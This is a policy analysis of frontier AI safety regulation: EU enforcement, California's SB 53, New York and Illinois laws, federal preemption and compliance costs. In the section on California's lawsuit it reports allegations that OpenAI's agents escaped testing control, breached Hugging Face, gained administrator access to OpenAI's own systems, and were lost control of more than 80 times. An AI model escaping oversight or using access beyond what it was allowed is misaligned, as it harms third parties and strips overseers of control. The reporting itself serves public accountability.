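The EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Suppose it suspects that the filters on Alder-2 are weak. It can ask Alder for documents, and a refusal or a misleading answer can lead to a fine even if the filters turn out to be adequate. If the documents aren't enough, the Office can demand access to the model and test it, or appoint outside experts to do so. It can then ask Alder to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Alder can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Act doesn't require the Office to announce a request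 for documents, so outsiders may learn of one only if the Office or the developer discloses it.

### How much a violation costs

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. For Alder, with revenue of $2 billion, it would be $60 million. These are the maximum fines, and the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted when it sets the amount.

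Suppose the $20 billion company can earn an extra $150 million by launching a model before its safeguards are ready, and expects a 10 percent chance of getting caught. The expected fine is at most $60 million in the EU and $100,000 in California, counting one violation. Neither would deter a company that cared only about money. The EU's maximum expected fine would exceed the extra profit if the chance of getting caught rose above 25 percent, but California's would be smaller than the profit even if the company were certain to be caught.

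California can narrow the gap by proving many violations, but SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one. Suppose Alder's framework promises ten precautions before each launch, and Alder launches a model with none of them. A court could treat this as one failure to follow the framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as ten, with a maximum of $10 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but it's unclear what counts as later. If the second to tenth failures all do, the maximum is $1 million + 9 × $3 million = $28 million. If a violation counts as later only once a court has ruled on an earlier one, the maximum is $10 million.

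Penalizing each broken promise separately would give companies another reason to write vague frameworks. A better rule would treat each launch or incident as one violation, cap the penalty at a share of revenue, and let the court set the amount based on how much risk the company created. The law should also add a daily penalty for a company that doesn't correct a violation after written notice. Otherwise, a company that had missed the deadline to publish a framework would have little financial reason to hurry.

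### Missing risk tiers at OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the AI industry, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 twice. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive had said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, and the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had failed to keep its safety commitments for such a model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying that a statement in the model's safety report had clarified ambiguous language in the framework (Nolan, 2026). If a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour when it launches a model, its commitments are weaker than readers of its framework would have thought.

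The second, more specific accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI gave none of these models the risk tiers promised in its framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the allegation on 14 September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance.

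The table compares the framework's four risk categories with Forlini's description of what OpenAI published about Astra. The article refers to tiers in all four categories, but the framework has none for harmful manipulation.

| Category | What the framework promises | What OpenAI published for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A tier from 1 to 3 | A "Critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework, but no tier |
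| Chemical and other unconventional weapons | A tier from 1 to 3 | Evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, but no tier |
| Loss of control | A tier from 1 to 3 | No matching section and no tier |
| Harmful manipulation | An assessment without tiers | No matching section |

A court would have to decide whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them. If OpenAI assigned Astra its tiers in an internal memo, it could say that it followed its framework. But SB 53 also requires a public summary of the risk assessment at launch, and an internal memo doesn't satisfy that duty. If no memo exists, OpenAI probably broke the framework too. The public documents can't show whether there is a memo, so the state would have to obtain OpenAI's internal records.

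OpenAI's best defence is that it did the same work under another name. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the governance framework explains how its practices fit the law's requirements. This is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, because readers who see Astra rated "Critical" learn that it has reached the highest level. It is much less convincing for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk, so there would be no result to translate into a tier. OpenAI would have to show that other tests in the system card, such as those of whether the model follows instructions, amounted to the promised assessment.

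If the state won, the penalty would again depend on how violations were counted. The maximum would be $1 million for one continuing failure, $3 million for three releases, and $9 million for three missing tiers in each of the three releases. OpenAI could also argue that the preview and the full release of GPT-5.6 were the same model, which would leave two releases.

The dispute also shows why a framework should specify where each result will appear. There would have been almost nothing to argue about if OpenAI had committed in its framework to stating each model's tier in its system card.

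### California's suit over the Hugging Face breach

Attorney General Rob Bonta's first major safety case against a frontier developer involves a different failure. He opened a formal investigation into the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. This was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Several other attorneys general have said they are investigating.

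The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly. It says OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while experimenting, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the breach that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled people by saying it kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also mentions an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

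OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure suggests a recurring problem but doesn't show how serious a typical case was, and it depends on how hard OpenAI looked for such cases.

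OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than normal practice. It doesn't help against the claim that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on whether what OpenAI said was true. IBTimes UK notes that no court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

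### Is SB 53 part of the case?

The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which begins California's Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which deals with public nuisances. SB 53's main duties are in a different part of the Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening pages cite those sections, and press accounts describe only unfair competition and public nuisance, so SB 53 isn't one of the two claims.

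SB 53 could still matter indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law bans *unlawful* business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and California courts let a plaintiff prove an unlawful practice by showing a violation of almost any other law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If one of those policies is the framework that SB 53 requires, the state could use the same facts to show that OpenAI violated SB 53 and therefore engaged in an unlawful practice.

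If the state doesn't use SB 53 at all, the obvious explanation would be that the law has few rules about unsafe experiments. It probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, and it sets no standard for secure testing beyond the developer's own promises. Older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53's penalty clause, which provides only for fines. California is asking for court orders, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and *disgorgement*, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

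If the state does use SB 53, a company that broke its framework could face a court order as well as a fine, and a judge could stop it from testing models until it did what it had promised. OpenAI would probably reply that the legislature chose a capped penalty for these violations and didn't intend anything more. Even if that argument failed, a legislature that wants court orders should authorize them in the statute, because a case that depends on combining two laws gives the company more to dispute.

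General laws have weaknesses too. According to IBTimes UK, a public nuisance under California law affects a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge with little knowledge of AI would have to weigh that harm against that value after the event, with few precedents. Developers also can't easily tell in advance which tests a judge would find unreasonable. According to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*, Bonta thinks the rule is simple: nobody should build or test things that can hurt people, including cars and toys, without proper safeguards. Carmakers, though, have detailed safety standards that specify many of those safeguards.

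The penalties are also much smaller per violation. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, so it would need 400 violations by one defendant to match the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for the two named defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
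| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each automated action in the attack | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each of a million misled users (an invented number) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

A court could conceivably reach the largest figures. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted individual marketing communications and found about 275,000 violations of this law and a related one on advertising. He imposed $344 million in penalties, which an appeal court cut to $302 million in 2022. A court that followed this approach might count each time OpenAI made a misleading statement about its testing. The deception claims could then cost OpenAI far more than those about the attack itself.

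### Getting the facts out of the company

Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI wouldn't hand over. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knows about. Bonta's office says OpenAI left detailed questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. On 16 September it had published a policy on disclosing such incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters.

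A company may have good reasons to resist a broad subpoena, which might expose customers' data, lawyers' advice or a weakness that attackers could still use. But the state can't judge those reasons without knowing what there is to disclose. A sensible first step would be to require a list of every incident, with its date, the model involved and the type of outside system the model reached. Disputes over the detailed logs could come later.

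SB 53's penalty clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures by a company to follow its own framework. It doesn't cover a refusal to answer the Attorney General, who has to rely on general subpoena powers and ask a court to enforce them. A new statute should give the enforcer a right to the records behind a framework and its test results, set a deadline of perhaps 14 days, and impose a daily penalty for missing it. The company could ask a judge to protect particular documents, but it would have to hand over the rest in the meantime.

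### Suits by private groups

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt further development.

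Unlike the state, private groups suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they themselves lost money or property. If they can, they may be able to use a violation of SB 53 to show an unlawful practice, as the state can. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalty, but these groups are asking for a court order instead. A legislature that wants one public enforcer to control such cases should therefore state whether private parties can rely on the statute in other suits.

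The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They cite, for example, a warning in a filing for Anthropic's share offering that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover. This reliance gives other companies a reason to describe their risks less frankly, which would undermine a law based on disclosure. The incentive is limited because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, and SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A legislature could reduce it further by providing that a frank risk assessment isn't by itself proof of wrongdoing, while still letting courts consider what the company did after writing it.

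### Can a state make a company publish its plans?

A developer could also challenge the duty to publish as a violation of the US First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. SB 53 requires a company to discuss catastrophic risk and explain its approach to it, even if the company thinks the risk is exaggerated.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, partly support this objection, though neither concerned frontier AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered a law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It found that the reports probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to take positions on controversial questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it considered a law that made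 online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce it. This duty seems very similar to a requirement to write a safety framework, and the court found that it was probably unconstitutional too.

But the reasoning in *NetChoice* also helps the state. The court objected to making companies judge whether other people's speech was harmful, and it suggested that a duty to report other kinds of risk from a service might be acceptable. A model's ability to break into a network is closer to a product hazard than to an opinion about speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court also allowed governments to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, provided the burden isn't undue. That case concerned advertising, and judges disagree about how far it extends. A developer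 would say that a framework isn't an advertisement and that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is controversial. The state's argument is also harder to make when the danger lies in the text a model produces, as it sometimes does with instructions for making a pathogen. The state could answer that it is asking about the model's abilities, not about anybody's opinions.

The objection is stronger against some duties than others. A state should be able to defend a requirement to report facts, such as an incident's date, the number of attempts in a test and the result. Illinois's requirement to justify changes to a framework is easier to challenge because it asks for the company's reasons. A duty to assess large-scale manipulation, like the one in the EU Code, would be even easier to challenge in the United States, since the company would have to say which persuasion it considers harmful. California,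 New York and Illinois avoid that problem by leaving manipulation out of their definitions.

The two Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind courts in New York or Illinois, so the same wording could be upheld in one state and struck down in another. A drafter can prepare for this by putting the requirements to report facts and to explain policy in separate sections, so that a court could strike down one without the other. The factual section should be useful on its own, so it should cover the tests the developer ran, their results, the safeguards in place at launch and the person responsible for each.

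## Adopting the template in another jurisdiction

Legislators have kept copying the same wording from state to state, even though courts might not treat it the same way everywhere. The table lists the laws in the order they were signed or adopted, followed by two pending bills and one that failed.

| | Date and status | Took over | Added | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act 2024, Code July 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Frameworks and thresholds from company practice | A wider list of risks, outside evaluation, a decision on whether the risk is acceptable | An early draft's firmer duty of outside testing |
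| South Korea | Passed December 2024; in force since January 2026 | Risk assessment, precautions, incident monitoring | Reports to the science ministry, a local representative for large foreign firms | A published framework |
| California | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Company frameworks, and a compute threshold from a 2023 federal order | Legal force, loss of control as a listed risk | SB 1047's duties on shutdown, audits and computing providers |
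| New York | Signed December 2025, rewritten March 2026; in force from January 2027 | California's definitions and framework | 72-hour reports, a specialist office, ownership statements | Its own ban on risky releases, whistleblower protection |
| Illinois | Passed and signed in 2026; in force from January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | California's and New York's text | Yearly independent audits | Some of California's remedies for whistleblowers |
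| Massachusetts (S. 2630) | Pending in June 2026 | Nearly all of SB 53 | Little | Little |
| Michigan (HB 4668) | Pending in June 2026 | A published safety protocol with risk assessments | Compulsory audits, a test based on spending | Loss of control, a fixed deadline for incident reports |
| Utah (HB 286) | Failed in early 2026 | California's thresholds and 15-day deadline | Child-protection plans for popular chatbots | None of the main duties |

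CSIS said in June that Michigan's bill was not close to final approval. The two-year sessions for both pending bills end around the turn of the year, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

New York was the quickest to start revising its law. Lawmakers introduced the rewrite on 6 January 2026, according to Mondaq, 18 days after Governor Hochul signed the original act.

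The template failed in Utah despite support from the state's governing party. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February a White House office wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

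South Korea's AI Basic Act is the main test of the template outside the West. It requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor for safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. A decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers don't have to publish a framework, so the law adopts the template's planning requirements but not its public disclosure. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines. It is too early to tell whether the ministry will learn much from what it receives.

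### Why the laws look alike

The EU's rules may have spread through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the *Brussels effect*. A company that has to meet strict rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, and then it has less reason to oppose similar laws at home.

CSIS doubts this explains the frontier AI laws. It argues they evolved together between late 2023 and 2025 because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the California report. The same few companies commented on nearly everything, and many of the same campaign groups, some with the same funders, took part on both sides of the Atlantic. The 10^26 threshold came from an executive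 order President Biden issued in October 2023, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark for their own. CSIS thinks SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", as New York and Massachusetts quickly moved to its wording.

The lock-in is easier to confirm than the earlier stage, because New York replaced its own protocol with California's framework. Shared authors show that ideas could have passed between California and the EU, but not in which direction. Bommasani, for example, could as easily have brought European ideas to Sacramento as Californian ideas to Brussels.

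Industry pressure could also have made the laws similar without much borrowing. If legislators start with very different bills and companies block whatever goes beyond their current practice, the bills that pass will be similar. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 became weaker after the tech industry lobbied against it.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

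- **Drafting records.** Dated drafts, emails and testimony would show who proposed each clause. If a clause appeared in the EU Code first and a state legislator then cited the Code for it, that would support the Brussels effect. If companies removed the same clause everywhere, that would support the explanation from industry pressure.
- **Reactions to a change.** The Commission will revise the Code at some point. If American bills follow within a year or two, the EU is probably leading.
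- **What companies do outside Europe.** OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation, which the Code requires and no state law does. This is some evidence of a Brussels effect on company documents, though not on statutes.
- **Adopters with no ties to these experts and companies.** South Korea isn't a clean case, because it co-hosted the 2024 summit where the companies made their commitments. Its compute threshold matches the American one, while its rules for "high-impact" uses of AI look more like the EU's.

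So far CSIS's explanation fits the American statutes best. None of the three states adopted the EU's lower compute threshold, wider list of risks or test of acceptable risk. But the lock-in seems weaker than CSIS suggests, since Illinois added audits and the main federal bill goes even further.

Three states have passed nearly the same text, and as of December 2026 only California's version is in force, so a legislator has reason not to count each adoption as a separate endorsement.

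### A procedure for the next adopter

The adopter should start by keeping the shared definitions. If a new state set catastrophic risk at 40 deaths instead of 50, Alder would have to check every threshold and assessment against a second figure, with almost no gain in safety. A definition is worth changing when it has a known fault, such as the rule that a loss of control counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill now before Congress, drops the injury requirement for loss of control and for stolen weights. A state that borrowed this wording would fix the fault and stay close to a possible federal law.

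The next step is to accept compliance with an equivalent law. California, New York and Illinois all have *equivalence clauses*, which let a developer meet certain duties by following another standard, but Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as covering only federal standards. None of the three accepts a filing made under another state's law or the EU Code. A wider clause could read:

> A developer complies with the framework duty if it has published a framework under a law that the agency recognises, files a copy here within five days of publishing or changing it, and follows it. A developer that fails to follow the framework violates this Act. The agency shall withdraw recognition if the other law no longer requires substantially the same content.

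The sentence about violations is essential because, without it, the adopter would be relying on California's Attorney General to protect its own residents. The agency should also recognise a specific dated version of the other law, because a legislature that accepts all future changes in advance lets another legislature write part of its law. Some state constitutions may not allow that.

The adopter then needs people to read what developers file. If it has no technical staff, it could hire two or three specialists and arrange to consult a larger office. New York's law makes this easier by letting the state's AI office share developers' reports with other government agencies at its discretion. An adopter that can't afford the specialists should require only copies of the frameworks and incident reports that developers file elsewhere. Sending copies costs developers almost nothing, and the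 adopter can ask for more once it has people to read it.

The adopter should add further duties only if it can enforce them. Illinois can enforce its audit rule fairly easily, because an official only has to check whether a signed report exists. A country with no access to Alder's servers couldn't check whether Alder had a working shutdown switch. The adopter should also decide whether its cities may write their own rules. Illinois and California bar this, while New York's act doesn't address the question. A bar seems sensible, because few cities could assess a frontier model and a developer would otherwise have to track every city's rules.

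### One set of documents for California, New York and the EU

Suppose Alder has signed the EU Code and wants to prepare one set of documents for all three places in 2027. Much of the work overlaps:

| Document | What Alder can share | Where it stops fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Thresholds, safeguards, security, governance and the incident plan | The EU adds risks such as manipulation, and a test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
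| Launch report | The description of the model and the test results | The states require a public report, while the EU's fuller model report goes to the AI Office |
| Incident report | The date, what happened and why it qualifies | The definitions, deadlines and recipients all differ |
| Registration | The company's name and address | New York asks who owns the company, and the EU asks for notice that the model has passed its compute threshold |

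Alder can write its framework "in detail", as New York requires, and use the same text in California. It can prepare every incident notice within 72 hours, which just meets New York's deadline and is well within California's. It would still have to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office within two days. As with the Hugging Face breach, if an attack injured nobody, Alder might have to report it to the AI Office but not to California or New York.

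The ownership statement has no counterpart in California. If Alder is privately held, it must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years, and renew the statement every two years.

Publishing one framework for both the EU and California could also give part of the EU Code legal force in California without any vote there. To satisfy the Code, Alder promises not to release a model whose cyber risk it finds unacceptable. California's law contains no such rule, but it requires Alder to comply with its own framework, so California can sue if Alder breaks that promise.

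Alder can avoid this by putting the European promises in an annex and stating that the annex isn't part of its American framework. A common core with an EU annex would still be much less work than three documents. Another jurisdiction that adopted the template and kept the shared definitions could use the core unchanged.

### What doesn't transfer

California has advantages that a smaller or more distant adopter lacks, including a market that no developer wants to leave. In a country of five million people, Alder might earn $3 million a year in profit. It would stay if it had to file copies of its Californian documents at a cost of $50,000, but it would probably withdraw if it had to pay $4 million a year for a separate national audit and testing programme. The country would then lose the product but still face much of the danger, because someone abroad could use Alder-2 to attack its hospitals.

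Several of the largest developers have their headquarters, staff and records in California, where a court can order them to produce documents. A foreign regulator might win a fine against Alder and have no way to collect it. South Korea's rule on local representatives gives officials somebody to contact, but a representative with no assets and no access to the logs may not be much help.

Legal powers vary as well. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can also sue under broad consumer and nuisance laws. A country without such laws would need to write some of those powers into its AI statute, and one whose regulators normally impose fines themselves should let them do so under that statute too. A country without an equivalent of the First Amendment could require developers to disclose more than an American state safely can.

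Government purchasing is one tool that does transfer to other jurisdictions. A small jurisdiction can choose to buy only from developers that have published a safety framework and agreed by contract to follow it. This won't influence a company that sells nothing to the government, but it needs no new agency, and the government can enforce the contract by cancelling it.

### Washington tries to displace the state laws

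American states have a further problem, because Congress can override their laws with federal law, which is called *preemption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

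An executive order can't repeal a state law. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, makes the same point about the president's authority. The White House letter to Utah had no legal force either. But the threat of a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which regulated how companies use AI rather than frontier models, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

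On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it paired a national version of the template with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. The 269-page draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption.

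The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier part and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It would go further than any of the three states:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks.
- Large developers would need a yearly audit, and the largest would also need a licensed private body to judge whether their precautions were adequate.
- State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and enforce the main duties.
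- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time.

In exchange, section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Under the bill as introduced, this preemption has no three-year limit and would last until Congress changed it, although Fiefia has complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

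The word "new" could cause trouble because California might argue that SB 53's duties, already in force, aren't new. The sponsors clearly meant to displace those duties, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. But judges don't have to follow a sponsor's summary, so Congress should name the laws in the bill itself.

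The clause would leave many state laws in force. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's suit over the Hugging Face breach, which rests on unfair competition and public nuisance, could probably continue. Whistleblower protection is also outside the clause's three areas, which matters because the bill gives employees no channel for reporting violations, a gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises. Oddly, section 9 might displace SB 53 but spare something like New York's original ban on releasing dangerous models, because such a ban isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. A developer would answer that the ban conflicts with the federal scheme, and courts can strike down a state law on that ground even when Congress hasn't expressly preempted it.

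### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of a national rule have a good case when the subject is catastrophic risk. A stolen model can do harm in every state, and few governments can afford a team that understands it. Officials in Washington can also consult intelligence agencies and negotiate with other countries. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, added at a debate on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and that the cost would fall hardest on small firms (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

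His point about small firms is much weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, since the full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. CCIA's figures are also less relevant to frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. Only a few of those laws concern frontier models, and the main ones are nearly identical.

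Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", although he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. His argument is weaker when the states pass similar laws, as they mostly have. The useful differences are Illinois's audits and New York's specialist office, and neither is fully under way. A federal law that displaced them in 2027 would end both before anyone had seen the results.

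OpenAI has backed an approach it calls "reverse federalism", which needs no preemption. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes it as matching state laws that add up to a national standard in practice. Companies get most of the benefit of a single rule as long as new states keep copying the existing laws. However, the approach doesn't provide the federal government's expertise, and one large state could break the pattern by passing a different law.

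The White House has also tried a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a deal to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, so it repeats parts of the template. No court can enforce the accord, and it doesn't displace any state law. But a company that copied the accord's promises into its own framework would make them enforceable in California, as with the pledges on embedded evaluators.

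Whether Congress should preempt the state laws depends on what it replaces them with. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace them with wider incident reporting, audits and a power to stop a dangerous model, which looks like a good trade if Congress funds the new office. Replacing them with the accord would leave the public with unenforceable promises.

### The position in December 2026

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she published a summary of a version with *floor preemption*, which would override state laws unless they protect people more than the federal law does. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and by the end of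 November Trahan hadn't released the full text.

A federal floor could be hard to apply. Suppose the federal law gave developers five days to report an incident and counted incidents in which nobody was hurt. Illinois's 72-hour deadline is stricter, but its definition of an incident is narrower. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, Illinois could keep its deadline, and Alder would have to follow the strictest piece of each law. If they compared whole laws, someone would have to decide whether a shorter deadline matters more than a broader definition. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by listing the subjects on which states may go further, such as audits, and setting one national form and deadline for incident reports.

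The original bill was still in committee in the autumn and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so a filibustered bill will need some Republican support even if Trump is willing to sign it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, and so many more Republicans. At the debate on 1 December, Butler didn't expect a bill to become law within a year and Fiefia wasn't confident of a comprehensive one, but Schruers expected some movement.

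The states may act sooner than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia's bill is due to return in Utah. Legislators drafting for 2027 should assume that their law will operate for at least a year before Congress acts. They should still put whistleblower protection and purchasing rules in separate sections, because those would probably survive either version of the federal bill.

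## Estimating what it costs

CCIA's $600 billion estimate is not much help in estimating what a frontier AI law costs the few companies it covers. Those companies pay to write and file documents, run evaluations, build safeguards and hire auditors, and they lose sales when a launch is late. The public pays for the officials who read the reports and enforce the law.

### Total cost and added cost

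Suppose Alder spends $8 million a year on testing and safeguards. If it would have spent $7 million without any law, the law adds $1 million. Critics tend to quote the full $8 million, and supporters the $1 million.

Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that its requirements for large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", in a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That is plausible for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published safety policies in 2023. The law's most visible added cost for them is the second document each wrote to comply. A company with no framework and little testing would face much higher costs if it promised to do what those two already did.

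The added cost can also change while spending stays the same. If competition would have led Alder to cut its budget to $3 million in 2028, and the law keeps it at $8 million, the law costs Alder $5 million that year. Alder's accounts wouldn't show this, because they record only what the company spent.

A law therefore costs most where it changes a company's behaviour most. Anyone who argues that a law will cost careful companies almost nothing must also accept that it will change little about what those companies do now.

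### Asking chatbots to count the hours

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, published an estimate for New York's RAISE Act on 11 June 2025. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with it. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At 2,080 working hours a year, the first-year range equals about half to one and a third full-time jobs.

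The bill was still in committee, and it differed a lot from the law that takes effect in January 2027. As Rinehart describes it, the bill required regular outside audits and five years of test records, banned unreasonably risky releases, protected whistleblowers, and set fines at 5 percent of a model's compute cost, rising to 15 percent. The final law drops the audits, the release ban and the whistleblower protection, but requires ownership statements. If the models' estimate was accurate for the bill, it is probably too high for the final law.

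In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the work that three rules would require. One was a proposed federal reporting rule for advanced AI. Officials expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if it covered all 15. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours per company, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

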